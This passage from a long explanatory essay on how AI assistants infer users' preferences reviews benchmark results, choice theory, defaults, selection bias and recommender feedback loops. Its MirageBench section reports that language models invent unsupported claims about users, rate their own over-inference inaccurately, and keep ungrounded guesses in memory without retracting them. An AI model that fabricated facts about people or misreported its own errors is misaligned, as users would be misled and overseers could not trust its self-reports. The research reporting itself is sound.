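| Say what stresses the user most | 22.0 | 38.2 | 9.1 | 30.7 | 39.8 |
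| Plan a weekend in a new city | 26.0 | 35.3 | 10.2 | 28.5 | 38.7 |
| Write a dating profile | 34.0 | 37.5 | 4.5 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Choose a $100 birthday gift | 40.0 | 32.9 | 8.8 | 18.3 | 27.0 |

Sun and colleagues round the range to 27% to 59% in their abstract, although the highest figure in their breakdown is 57.8%. Nobody could do the tasks near the top of the range from three facts. A letter of recommendation has to credit the candidate with achievements, and a user who asks what the model thinks their home looks like is inviting it to make something up. The judge's instructions made no allowance for this. If a user requested a weekend itinerary and the model wrote that they were planning a weekend trip, the judge counted the claim as fabricated because none of the three facts was about travel.

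The average of 41.6% therefore overstates how much these models invent without encouragement. The gift figure of 27% is a better guide to ordinary use, though it is still high.

The "reasonable" class, however, is broad enough to include calling someone a night owl because they were up at 4 a.m. once. This infers a lasting trait from a single event, which is the same weakness as inferring a dislike of meat from one risotto. A judge applying this standard could well accept the note "might dislike meat", so MirageBench may miss some of the errors that matter most for an assistant learning from choices.

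Relying on an AI judge seems to have done less harm. A person classified 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge 95% of the time about whether a claim was over-inference. Still, it would be worth trying a second AI judge, which the researchers did not do, because the model with the second-lowest rate, Claude Opus 4.6, comes from the same company as the judge.

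### Why models are poor judges of their own claims

Having each model check its own work may not solve the problem, because its ratings can differ widely from the judge's. Sun and colleagues had each model list the claims it had just made after each task and sort them into the same four classes. Qwen3-8B classed only 13% of its claims as over-inference, the lowest share of any model, while the judge gave it the highest, 49%. Kimi K2.5 gave itself the highest share, 58%, but the judge put it at 43%, near the middle.

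Across the twelve models, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.60, so the models that reported the least over-inference tended to commit the most. With only twelve models, the estimate is rough, and its 95% confidence interval (−0.90 to +0.06) includes zero. But even a correlation of zero would make self-reports useless for choosing between models. The mismatch likely arises because models differ in how readily they call a guess reasonable, so a model can report little over-inference simply because it judges guesses leniently.

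Self-audits work better within a single model, where the leniency is the same for every answer. The researchers paired answers above that model's median for over-inference with answers below it, then checked how often the self-audit ranked them correctly. Qwen3-8B ranked 58% of pairs correctly and Qwen3.6-plus 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. A company could therefore use a model's audits to find its most doubtful answers, but not to show that the model is safer than a competitor's.

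The models also did far better when asked to list everything they could reasonably infer from the three facts. The judge found errors in only 0.7% to 4.6% of these inferences. The rates are not strictly comparable, because listing inferences is easier than writing a dating profile. Still, the models were evidently fairly good at identifying what the facts supported, and much of the invention came from the kind of text they had to produce.

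### Whether the guesses end up in memory

An invented detail in a birthday suggestion does little harm if the system doesn't save it. To find out what models save, Sun and colleagues ran a pilot in which twelve models each updated a memory file over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's file grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125, and nine of the models added attributes at a nearly constant rate.

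The pilot covered only two users, and its prompt told the models not to remove earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so the list of entries was almost certain to grow. It is more worrying that the researchers never saw a model withdraw an inference because of a contradiction, even though the prompt allowed it. For example, GPT-5.5 kept the entry "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

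*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* examines 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved about actual users and finds 84% of them directly grounded in what the user had said. The remaining entries, more than 300, may or may not be true. Still, 16% is far below the three quarters of claims that were ungrounded in MirageBench. People tell a chatbot much more than three facts, and saving a note requires less guessing than describing a stranger's apartment. An assistant that tracks someone's orders is closer to the MirageBench case, because it has only a few events and no explanation of them.

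### Guesses that say they are guesses

MirageBench makes no exception for guesses that the model presents as guesses, though perhaps it should. One risotto order isn't enough to conclude that a diner dislikes meat, but it can support a 26% probability that they do, if the assumptions behind that number are right. Such a guess is not an error, even if the diner turns out to love meat.

Most of the information in a flag, however, comes from the number. Adding "may" or "possibly" to a note is easy but rules out very little. In the worked example, one diner in ten dislikes meat, so "may dislike meat" was already true of this diner before they ordered. A flag is informative only if guesses marked 26% are right about 26% of the time.

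*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that observes what a person does on a computer and writes statements about them, each with a confidence score. When a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system might give "is invited to a friend's wedding" a score of 1.0 and "needs to buy or rent a suit" a score of 0.4. It also estimates how quickly each statement will go out of date, so that a passing state isn't recorded as a lasting trait. In a test on the email of 18 people, the participants rated 76% of the statements about themselves as accurate, and 100% of those with the highest confidence. The less confident statements were wrong more often, as they should be. The test was small, and an inbox contains far more explanation than a list of restaurant orders, so the system might do worse with the orders alone.

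A flag also has to remain in effect until somebody uses the note. The DeepSeek model in the HabitusMem test was given the scope of each preference and mostly ignored it, and a model could ignore a probability just as easily. The number may also disappear earlier, when a system condenses old records. Sun and colleagues point to evidence that condensing conversations into memories can preserve a misconception while discarding the context that would have corrected it. For example, shortening "dislikes meat, probability 26%" to "dislikes meat" would bring back the original error.

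## How the menu, the default and the company shape a choice

Even a lasting preference can depend on the setting. A person's ranking of two dishes is context-dependent if it changes with something else about the situation, such as a third dish on the menu, a preselected option or the people at the table. A diner might genuinely prefer risotto to steak among vegetarian friends but steak to risotto at home.

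Many changes in what people order don't involve context dependence. Suppose a canteen serves three meat dishes and one meatless dish, then replaces one of the meat dishes with a lentil stew. If a customer values all the dishes equally, the Boltzmann formula gives a 25% chance of a meatless lunch before the change and a 50% chance after it. The customer still values all the dishes equally, but someone who had only the sales figures might conclude that customers were starting to like meat less.

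### Two rules for consistent choices

The weak axiom of revealed preference requires people's choices to be consistent. If a diner orders risotto when steak is available, they should never order steak when risotto is available, whatever else is on the menu. Economists use such conditions both to define rational choice and to make predictions that people's behaviour could refute, as Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) point out in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*.

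A related rule, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that whatever a person chooses from a menu, they also choose from any shorter menu that still includes it (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002, *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*). Removing a dish that a diner didn't order should not change what they order.

For someone who picks exactly one dish from every possible menu, the weak axiom and the independence of irrelevant alternatives are equivalent. Suppose a person picks risotto from one menu and steak from another, although both menus offer both dishes. This breaks the weak axiom. It also breaks independence, because if removing the other dishes made no difference, the person would have to pick both risotto and steak from a menu of just those two, and they can pick only one. Conversely, suppose a person picks A from a long menu, but picks B after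 some dishes other than A and B are removed. They have picked A over B and B over A, which breaks the weak axiom.

Such a person satisfies the rules exactly when a single ranking of the listed dishes explains all their choices. If they break the rules, there is no such ranking for an assistant to discover.

The Boltzmann formula has a version of the second rule built in. The odds of choosing salmon over steak depend only on the values of those two dishes, so adding a third dish can't change the odds. Suppose a diner picks salmon over steak nine times out of ten from one kind of menu, and steak over salmon nine times out of ten from another. A learner that uses the formula and has equal amounts of data from each menu will conclude that the diner values the two dishes equally, and will wrongly predict an even split on both menus.

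### The diner and the frog's legs

In 1957, Luce and Raiffa described a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant. The waiter offers him salmon or steak, and he orders the salmon. The waiter then returns to apologise for not mentioning that the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails. The diner wants neither, but he changes his order to steak.

He has broken both rules, but he is being sensible. A mediocre kitchen can ruin a steak, and in his experience only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails.

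Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a party guest who prefers apples is offered several pears and one apple. He takes a pear because he thinks it rude to take the last apple. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one.

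An obvious reply is that the diner and the guest are consistent once their options are described more fully. The diner turned down a steak from a doubtful kitchen and later accepted one from a good kitchen. The guest turned down the last apple, which is a different option from an apple when others remain. Bhattacharyya and colleagues generalize this reply. They treat taking a dish from one menu and taking it from another as the same choice unless the choices differ in some feature that matters to the person.

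They also think Sen's point survives, since somebody has to know what the person cares about before deciding which features matter. This seems right. If any difference counted, steak on Monday's menu and steak on Tuesday's would be different options, so nobody could ever break the weak axiom. An assistant could then learn nothing about what someone would pick from the next menu from their past choices.

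Kalai and colleagues try to do without such knowledge by counting how many rankings it takes to explain all of a person's choices. Two rankings explain the choices of Luce and Raiffa's diner, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. But the method can explain any behaviour with enough rankings, and when there are many options, almost every possible pattern of choices needs nearly as many rankings as there are options.

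Counting the rankings needed to explain someone's choices can also miss a simple reason for them. Some people always order the second-cheapest wine, perhaps because they believe the cheapest is undrinkable. Explaining this habit across every possible selection from 16 wines takes four rankings, none of which includes the belief about cheap wine. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, their method ignores what the options are. A learner given only a record of what people ordered would have the same problem.

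### Information, norms and biases

Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a menu can reasonably change a choice. In one, the chooser gets information from the menu, as Luce and Raiffa's diner does. He cares about the quality of the steak, which anyone can describe without mentioning the menu, and seeing frog's legs on the menu changes only his estimate of that quality. In another of Sen's examples, a woman accepts a man's invitation to coffee a few hours after meeting him. When he adds that she could smoke marijuana with him instead, she learns something about him from the offer and decides to go home.

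The party guest follows a social norm. He knows enough about the apple, but he also cares about not taking the last fruit of its kind, and we cannot describe that concern without referring to what else is on the tray.

A menu can also trigger a bias, so that an extra dish changes what the diner orders without telling them anything useful or affecting anything they care about.

An assistant has to treat these cases differently. If a trusted friend had vouched for the kitchen, the diner would presumably have ordered steak with or without frog's legs on the menu, so an assistant should record that he likes steak when it is well cooked. The guest would probably eat the last apple if he were alone at home, so an assistant that does his shopping should buy apples. A diner who switched because of a bias might want the assistant to ignore the extra dish. But all three people could leave the same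 record, in which a new option appears and the person switches from one old option to another.

### The middle of the menu

The compromise effect is the tendency to choose options in the middle of a range. Psychologists and marketing researchers had mostly studied it by asking people to make hypothetical choices. In *The Compromise Effect in Action*, Pinger, Ruhmer-Krell and Schumacher (2016) looked for it in the till records of a restaurant in rural north-eastern Germany, which covered 88,113 main courses ordered between January 2002 and May 2009.

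The restaurant used 21 different menus in that time. Each grouped 24 to 30 main courses into six categories, such as fish, venison and steaks, and listed the dishes in each category from cheapest to most expensive. On nine occasions the owner added one dish at the cheap or expensive end of a category without changing its other dishes or prices, which made the dish previously at that end a compromise option.

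If every customer orders their favourite dish, adding a new dish can lower an old dish's share of orders but can't raise it. But in eight of the nine cases, the share of the dish that had become a compromise rose, by between 0.9 and 5.1 percentage points. Only two of these rises were statistically significant, one of them at the lenient 10% level.

The largest case compares 4,265 orders from before the new dish was added with 5,367 from after. The new dish, the most expensive in its category, took 9.5% of orders. Under the Boltzmann formula, it would have drawn the same proportion of customers from each of the other dishes, cutting the share of the next most expensive dish from 27.1% to 24.5%. Instead, that dish's share rose to 28.8%. Its position in the middle of the price range may therefore account for about 4% of all orders.

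These numbers are modest, and the paper's summaries of them are a little confusing. The abstract gives the average gain as 5 per cent of market share, but the conclusion gives it as 5 percentage points, which would be a much bigger effect. The nine raw changes average 1.6 percentage points. The shares are also measured within a category, and the customers were different people before and after each change. If a new venison dish drew customers away from the fish, shares within the venison category could shift even if nobody changed how they ranked any two dishes.

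To use the rest of the data, the researchers fitted statistical models to all the menu changes. In a model of the whole menu, being the most expensive dish in a category cut a dish's orders by around 20%, about as much as raising its price by one euro. Being the cheapest or in the middle made no significant difference. But the owner may have put popular dishes in the middle on purpose. In a further analysis designed to allow for this, the researchers found strong effects for all three positions.

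Some exceptions suggest that customers also compared dishes across categories. The cheapest venison dish benefited from being the cheapest, perhaps because venison was the most expensive category and its cheapest dish was still mid-priced. The most expensive dish in the cheapest category, vegetarian, also benefited from its position.

It is unclear whether the compromise effect is a bias. A customer who knows little about venison might reasonably treat the range of prices as information, or expect a middling dish to suit them because they know their tastes are fairly average. The effect tended to be stronger for expensive foods such as fish and steak than for familiar, cheap ones, which fits this explanation. Pinger and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which theory is right.

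Company seemed to matter as well, since the effect was significant for bills with more than one main course but not for bills with only one. People eating together might follow a norm of avoiding the most expensive dish so as not to look greedy, and the cheapest so as not to look stingy. But only about 7% of bills listed a single main course, so the estimate for lone diners is imprecise. People who eat out alone may also differ from those who don't, and some who appeared to be alone may have been friends paying separately. When a table shared one bill, the record doesn't show who ordered what.

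These results are fairly reassuring for an assistant that infers preferences from orders. An effect that changes a few orders in a hundred adds some noise to the inference but won't reverse it. Other features of the setting can distort it much more.

### Defaults

A default is what a person gets if they do nothing. Suppose the diner had eaten the mushroom risotto at a conference that served it to everyone who hadn't ticked a box for steak. The diner may never have noticed the box.

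An invented example shows how much this could matter. Two conferences each have 1,000 guests, 100 of whom dislike meat, as in the restaurant example. At one, the default lunch is steak, and 95 of the guests who dislike meat ask for risotto, as do 45 of the other 900. At the other, the default is risotto, and 99 of the guests who dislike meat keep it, as do 765 of the others.

Guests at the two conferences have identical tastes, but 14% eat risotto when steak is the default and 86% when risotto is. An observer unaware of the defaults might apply the restaurant's figures, under which 95% of people who dislike meat and 30% of everyone else order a meatless dish. They would then calculate from the 86% that about 87% of those guests dislike meat. The 14% would at least show them that their choice model is wrong, because under it at least 30% of any crowd would order a meatless dish.

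The default changes the evidence about each guest too:

| What the guest did | Probability that they dislike meat |
|---|---|
| Asked for risotto when the default was steak | 68% |
| Ordered a meatless dish in the restaurant | 26% |
| Kept the default risotto | 11% |
| Asked for steak when the default was risotto | 0.7% |

Keeping the default barely raises the probability from its initial 10%. Choosing the default risotto at three such conferences would raise it to only 15%, even if the lunches were independent. An assistant that mistook those lunches for restaurant orders would put it at 78%. Going against a default is much more informative, because the guest had to want something enough to ask for it.

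People may keep a default because they didn't read the form, because they take it as the organiser's recommendation, or because they don't want to be the guest who asks for something special. These reasons correspond roughly to a bias, information and a norm, so even when the record includes the default, we can't be sure why a guest kept it.

### Options the person never had

A guest who didn't notice the box for steak effectively didn't have steak as an option. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a learner is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In its example, a shop sells a cheap, plain packet of peanuts and an expensive one with flashy packaging and fewer peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes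 flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

A learner can include options that the person did not have, miss options that they did have, or do both. The researchers compared these errors in simulations. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited set across a 20-by-20 grid containing lava and a goal. A simulated robot then used the Boltzmann formula, with an incorrect set of the routes available to the person, to infer how much the person cared about lava and about time.

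The measure of harm was regret, which here means how much worse the robot then did, by the person's standards, than it would have done with the correct choice set. For scale, reaching the goal was worth 2. Much depended on whether the best route on either list was one the person could actually have chosen:

| The robot's error | Could the person have chosen the best route? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
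| Missed real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Assumed extra options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Did both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Assumed extra options | No | 0.228 |
| Did both | No | 2.059 |

When the person could take the best route, the errors made hardly any difference on average. A proof by Freedman and colleagues explains this result for the first two rows. If the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the robot's set with the person's turns a missed option into an extra one and reverses the sign of the regret. The gains and losses therefore cancel when the two situations are equally likely.

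A restaurant example shows the cause of the failure in the last row. Suppose a diner likes steak best and chicken second, but the kitchen has run out of both, so the waiter offers risotto or an omelette. The diner takes the risotto. The assistant believes the options were steak, chicken and risotto, so it infers that the diner prefers risotto to the other two, when it is actually their least favourite of the three. If the assistant's list had also included the omelette, it would still have been wrong about the steak and chicken, but it would have learned correctly that the diner prefers risotto to an omelette.

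Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err on the side of assuming a large choice set. If the learner's list includes everything the person could have chosen, and the person had more than one option, the list will normally contain something worse than their choice, so the learner can't infer the exact reverse of their preferences.

The argument for this advice is stronger than the numerical evidence for it. Each average comes from 24 runs, and the median regret was zero for every type of error. One run with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of the 2.059 average. The researchers also drew most of the choice sets at random, which they admit is unrealistic, because people don't overlook options at random.

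Another simulation used a more realistic reason for overlooking options. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to assume that they should finish at a goal. They missed a route that would have suited them better, which never reached the goal but avoided the lava completely. The robot wrongly assumed that they had considered this route and rejected it, and this mistake produced a regret of 0.666.

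Assuming a large choice set would not have prevented this error or the one about the peanuts, because both came from including an option that the person hadn't considered. Assuming a large set protects against the worst outcome but leads to more ordinary mistakes, so it is a fallback for a learner that can't find out what the person noticed. Freedman and colleagues also propose that a robot could check its list with the person when a choice looks odd. If someone picks a dish that the assistant's list left out, that choice at least shows that the list is wrong.

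### An assistant that misreads the menu

An assistant can also get the choice set wrong when it gives advice. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, model an AI that interprets a menu and then recommends the best option in that interpretation. In their example, a user asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation. If the AI interprets "economics" too broadly, it may recommend a paper from a political science journal, and the user does not see the interpretation behind the recommendation.

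One of their examples is abstract but easy to follow with dishes. The user ranks steak first, risotto second and an omelette third. The AI has learned this ranking perfectly, but it mixes up the names. It takes steak for risotto, risotto for an omelette and an omelette for steak.

| Actual menu | Menu as the AI interprets it | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Steak, risotto | Risotto, omelette | Risotto |
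| Risotto, omelette | Omelette, steak | Steak, which is not on the menu |
| Steak, omelette | Risotto, steak | Steak |
| All three | All three | Steak |

The AI always recommends the user's favourite dish from the menu it believes is available, so its choices from those believed menus never break the weak axiom. On the actual menus, however, it recommends risotto over steak, then switches to steak when an omelette becomes available. Luce and Raiffa's diner switches in the same way, but he has a good reason. A user who saw only the first recommendation might suspect that the AI thinks they dislike meat, although its record of their tastes is correct.

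Good recommendations don't prove that the AI has the right ranking. Kops and Tsakas start by assuming only that adding dishes to a menu never removes any from the AI's interpretation of it. They show that, under this assumption, several rankings can fit the same recommendations, so an AI might have given perfect advice so far while ranking some dishes differently from the user.

If the AI's only fault is that it swaps names, as in the example, a user can work out both the swaps and the ranking. The user first finds the swaps with menus of one dish. If the AI recommends risotto from a menu containing only steak, it interprets "steak" as risotto. The user can then find the ranking with menus of two dishes. With ten dishes, this takes 55 of the 1,023 possible menus.

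The paper is purely theoretical, and it assumes an AI that always gives the same answer to the same menu, which real language models often don't. The shortcut also works only for swapped names. For example, an assistant that skips the second page of a menu would pass every test with a single dish and still recommend the best dish on page one.

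## Choices that never enter the record

Data about choices can be biased in two ways. The person may have chosen with a bias, perhaps by keeping a preselected dish without reading the form, or the record may contain an unrepresentative sample of their choices. The second problem, called selection bias, can occur even when the person chose well. For example, a diner who cooks steak at home and orders risotto when out can seem to avoid meat if only their restaurant orders are recorded.

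### Twenty canteen lunches

Suppose an assistant has a record of a diner's 20 lunches at a work canteen. The canteen served meat on only four of those days, and the diner chose it on three of them, or 75% of the time. As a share of all 20 lunches, that is only 15%, which looks like a dislike of meat.

Both percentages are correct. The 15% is how often this person eats meat in this canteen, which would help the cook decide how much to buy. The 75% is a better guide to what the person likes, but it comes from only four lunches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%.

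The mistake gets worse if the assistant uses Bayes' rule. If it applies the figures from the restaurant example to all 20 lunches, as if the diner had turned down meat 17 times, it will be 99.99% sure that the diner dislikes meat. If it leaves out the 16 days when meat wasn't on the menu, that probability falls to about 0.01%. Both figures are too extreme, because lunches in the same canteen aren't independent, but they show how much the missing menus can change the answer.

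Even with the canteen's menus, the data can still miss some of a diner's choices. If the diner goes to a burger van whenever the canteen's food looks dull, the canteen's till doesn't record those lunches.

### What children make of a sample

Even young children seem to take into account the options a person had. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment by the psychologists Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, in which three- and four-year-olds watched a puppet called Squirrel take five toys from a box. In one version, all five were red discs. Some children saw a box of only red discs, some saw a box that was half red discs and half blue flowers, and some saw a box with only 18% red discs. Each child was then shown a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder, and picked the one they thought Squirrel liked. The experimenter ran the procedure twice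 with different toys.

| Share of the box that was the chosen toy | Chance of drawing five in a row blindly | Average number of times children picked that toy, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 3% | 1.29 |
| 18% | 0.02% | 1.67 |

(The middle column is a simple calculation that treats the mix in the box as constant.)

Squirrel did the same thing each time, but the children drew a stronger conclusion when chance was a less plausible explanation. A child guessing among three toys would average 0.67. The 0.96 for the first box is a little higher, though Lucas and colleagues note that the difference isn't statistically significant. They suggest that if the difference is real, the children may have thought Squirrel was free to take nothing.

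The same researchers tested toddlers aged 18 to 24 months, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*. An adult took five toys of one kind from a box and played happily with them, whether that kind made up 18% or 82% of the box. The toddlers inferred a preference for that kind only when it made up 18%.

The 16 canteen days without meat are like the box that held only red discs. The children could see what was in the box, but an assistant that receives only a list of orders has no record of what the canteen offered, so it can't correct for missing options as a toddler does.

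### Weighting by the chance that an option was available

Statisticians have a standard correction for uneven records, called inverse propensity weighting. The propensity is the probability that an observation gets into the record. Here it is the chance that the canteen serves meat on a given day, since only then can the assistant observe whether the diner takes it. The correction divides each observation by its propensity:

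estimated rate = (1 ÷ N) × sum of (y ÷ p) over the lunches with meat on the menu

N is the total number of lunches, y is 1 if the diner took the meat and 0 if not, and p is the chance that the menu included meat that day. If p is always 0.2, each meat lunch counts five times, once for itself and four times for similar lunches when meat wasn't on the menu. With three meat lunches out of 20, the estimate is 3 × 5 ÷ 20, or 75%. Setting p to 1, as if the canteen always served meat, returns the estimate to the misleading 15%.

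The formula gives the same answer as simple counting when p is constant, but it becomes useful when p varies. Suppose ten of the lunches fell on cold days, when the canteen serves meat 30% of the time, and ten on warm days, when it serves meat 10% of the time. The canteen served meat on three cold days and one warm day, and the diner ate it on all three cold days but refused it on the warm one. The estimate is now (3 ÷ 0.3 + 0 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 20, or 50%. That fits someone who wants meat only in cold weather, since half the days were cold. Simple counting gave 75%, which was too high because the canteen offered meat mostly on cold days, when the diner wanted it.

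The single warm lunch counts as ten, so if the diner had accepted the meat that day, the estimate would have been 100% instead of 50%. The formula is right on average over many repetitions, but any one estimate can be far off when it depends on a few heavily weighted events. The estimate can exceed 100% if the canteen happens to serve meat more often than expected. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which keeps the estimate from exceeding 100% but introduces a small bias.

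Real data can be much more lopsided than the canteen's. In *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026), which tested the method on retail items, the ratio between weights reached 681,289 to 1. The paper recommends averaging within groups instead of weighting when the largest weight is more than 100 times the median. For the canteen, this would give 100% for cold days and 0% for warm days. The warm figure would still come from one lunch, but it would no longer distort the cold one.

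### Options the diner never saw

If the canteen never serves lamb, the propensity for lamb is zero. The record contains no lamb lunches to weight, and calculating a weight would require dividing by zero. The method therefore assumes that every option had some chance of appearing. When it fails, as *DOLCE* (2025) points out, the data contain no information about the missing options. The usual repairs, such as trimming extreme weights, tend to change the question to one about the options that did appear.

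An assistant could still guess from other people's records that someone who likes beef will like lamb, since people who like one often like the other. That might be a good guess, but this diner's lunches can't confirm or refute it.

This matters a great deal for recommendation, which often aims to find something good that the person hasn't met yet. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025), a critique of recommender research, calls this the core issue. Researchers usually test a system by whether it can predict the items people found in the past. Correcting for what an earlier system displayed helps with items it displayed rarely, but can't show whether people would have loved the ones it never displayed.

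### Ratings that are missing for a reason

Film viewers do much of the selecting themselves, because they mostly watch and rate what they expect to like, whereas in the canteen the cook decided what got into the record. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", meaning here that the chance of a rating being absent depends on what the rating would have been. A shortage of one-star ratings may just mean that people are good at avoiding films they would hate.

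In *Recommendations as Treatments*, the work that brought propensity weighting into this area, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) showed how badly this can mislead anyone testing a recommender. They artificially completed a set of film ratings, then hid about 95% of them in a realistic pattern that made a one-star rating 64 times less likely to be visible than a four-star one. They compared two flawed predictors. Half of the first's five-star predictions were for films that deserved one star, and half of the second's were for films that deserved four.

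The second predictor is better, with an average error of 0.026 stars across all ratings, compared with 0.102 for the first. On the visible ratings alone, however, the first looked better, with an error of 0.011 stars compared with 0.173 for the second. The first predictor's worst mistakes were on films that hardly anyone had rated. Reweighting the visible ratings, using the known probability that each would be visible, recovered the true errors almost exactly.

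Outside a simulation, researchers have to estimate the propensities. Schnabel and colleagues did this for a set of Yahoo song ratings, using a small sample in which people had rated songs picked at random. Weighting then cut the average error on random songs from 1.154 to 0.810 stars. For coats in a mock online shop, they estimated propensities from features of the shoppers and the coats, without a random sample, and the error fell only from 0.920 to 0.860. The two data sets differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it makes sense that a random sample would help, since even ten random songs can include music that a person dislikes and would never choose to rate.

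*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) suggests that a modern record still leaves out a lot. The study used data from the film site MovieLens, which asked members in 2023 and 2024 how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later. Members' expectations had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions. The researchers also trained three recommenders on up to 33 million ratings, and their predictions had correlations of 0.54 to 0.59, still lower than the members' own.

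A member may have disliked a film's trailer, or loved the director's earlier films without rating them, and the database records neither. For old films with plenty of ratings, however, the trained recommenders did as well as the members or better, so the missing knowledge matters most where there are few ratings.

Chen and colleagues recognise that their study has a selection problem of its own. Members ignored 98.8% of the site's three million prompts, and only about 2% of the 26,020 expectations they gave led to a usable rating. Someone who wrongly expects to hate a film will rarely watch it and find out. Members kept their lead when the researchers reweighted the sample to represent films with a realistic chance of getting a rating, but this reweighting leaves out the films members were almost certain to avoid.

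### A system that learns from its own suggestions

Selection bias can reinforce itself when the same system chooses what a person sees and learns from what they do. Suppose that after the first risotto, with the probability of dislike at 26%, the assistant stops suggesting meat. The diner then picks a meatless dish from each of the next four lists, which contain nothing else. If the assistant treats these as four more ordinary restaurant orders, its estimate climbs to 97%, although the correct probability is still 26%. The four orders share a common cause, as did those of the diner with the sore tooth, but here the cause is the assistant's decision to stop suggesting meat.

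In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For a 2022 campaign, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these videos higher for a randomly chosen group of users until each had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second.

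The reminders backfired, raising late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues think the platform had been underestimating how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so those users had few chances to reveal their interest, and the system got little data that could correct its estimate. The researchers call this feedback "self-censoring". The campaign accidentally broke the cycle, and the system went on recommending more celebrity content. The random assignment is good evidence that the campaign caused the increase. The explanation is less certain, since the researchers inferred it from changes in what users saw and watched, and they describe the results only as consistent with it. The lasting effect of so slight a change is also surprising.

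If they are right, the platform learned something true about its users' viewing preferences. But it may not have made them happier, since more people ended up watching videos at 3 a.m.

The usual remedy is to explore by occasionally showing something that the current estimate doesn't favour. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) recommends more variety when a system's estimate of what a user wants is very uncertain. The assistant could put a steak on one list in ten, chosen at random. A diner who likes meat, and orders it 70% of the time when it is available, would take about 14 dinners on average to order one. If they ordered the first steak they saw, the probability of dislike would fall from 26% to about 2.5%. With random exploration, the propensity is also known exactly, so the assistant doesn't have to estimate the weights.

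People who really do dislike meat will get a few unwanted suggestions, which seems acceptable for a restaurant list. It would be less acceptable if the assistant were ordering the food itself, or if the diner had an allergy. The assistant also has to keep track of what else was on each list. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) explains that a system can underrate an item because it usually appeared beside popular alternatives, even if it appeared often. For example, a steak that is always listed with the diner's favourite risotto will look unpopular.

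### The OpenTable tags

In November 2025, Kat Menter, a host at a Michelin-starred restaurant in Austin, Texas, posted a video about notes that had started to appear beside guests' bookings. OpenTable, the restaurant's reservation service, labelled them "AI-assisted". BroBible's *'Dines Longer Than The Average Guest'* lists some of them. Most named drinks the guest often ordered, but others marked people as high spenders, frequent reviewers or slow eaters. Menter's own note said she liked juice. Her restaurant doesn't serve juice, so she concluded the information came from other restaurants.

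Preston confirmed in *Your online reservations are telling restaurants all about you*, written for The Verge, that OpenTable connects to the tills of many restaurants. If a guest gives a phone number or email address that matches an OpenTable account, the company can link the bill to that account, even if the guest didn't book through OpenTable.

Menter told Preston that many of the tags "just seem random" and that her restaurant was skeptical of them. She also warned, according to Fox News, that one business dinner can mark someone as a high spender, and that eating with friends who order cocktails can make a guest look like a cocktail lover.

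A single business dinner could wrongly earn a guest the high-spender tag, which compares their spending per person with that of the average OpenTable guest. Someone who spends $40 at each of four dinners and then $240 on a company card averages $80, twice what they normally spend. OpenTable hasn't published its formula, so it may guard against such cases, but Menter's experience suggests otherwise. The cocktail problem is worse because the system attributes everything the table ordered to the account holder, so each night out with friends who drink adds false evidence that a teetotaller does too.

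The tags also depend on which meals the system records. Menter says she loves brunch, which probably explains the juice. Someone whose recorded meals are mostly brunches may look like a juice drinker even if they have wine with every dinner. The system records nothing from meals at home or at restaurants without a connected till.

OpenTable spokesperson Mary-Kate Smitherman told Preston that the tags were a test feature, available only to restaurants on the Pro plan, and that they might help a server suggest a dish the guest will love. She said the AI only sorts menu descriptions, such as classifying "glass of cabernet" as red wine, and doesn't process individual guests' data. Users can opt out by unticking a box that lets OpenTable use till information.

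This reply is mainly about privacy and has little on accuracy. If the AI only sorts drinks into categories, it isn't the source of the errors that worried Menter, since a system can classify every cabernet correctly and still attribute it to the wrong person at the table.

Restaurants have since gained more ways to use such data. PYMNTS's *Square and OpenTable Unite Restaurant Transaction Data and Guest Insights* (2026) reports that OpenTable expanded its partnership with the payments company Square in August 2026 to let restaurants manage reservations, payments and guest data. *Hospitality Shouldn't Require So Much Data* (Saxena, 2026), published in October, reports that restaurants now ask even walk-in guests for a phone number so that staff can look up their profiles. It cites an *Atlantic* article by Brett Martin, who found that the owner of a New Orleans restaurant knew which friend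 had joined him and that he had enjoyed the crawfish dumplings. A note like this is more intrusive than a "cocktails" tag but better evidence, because it records who was at the table and how the guest liked the food.

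## Choosers with systematic biases

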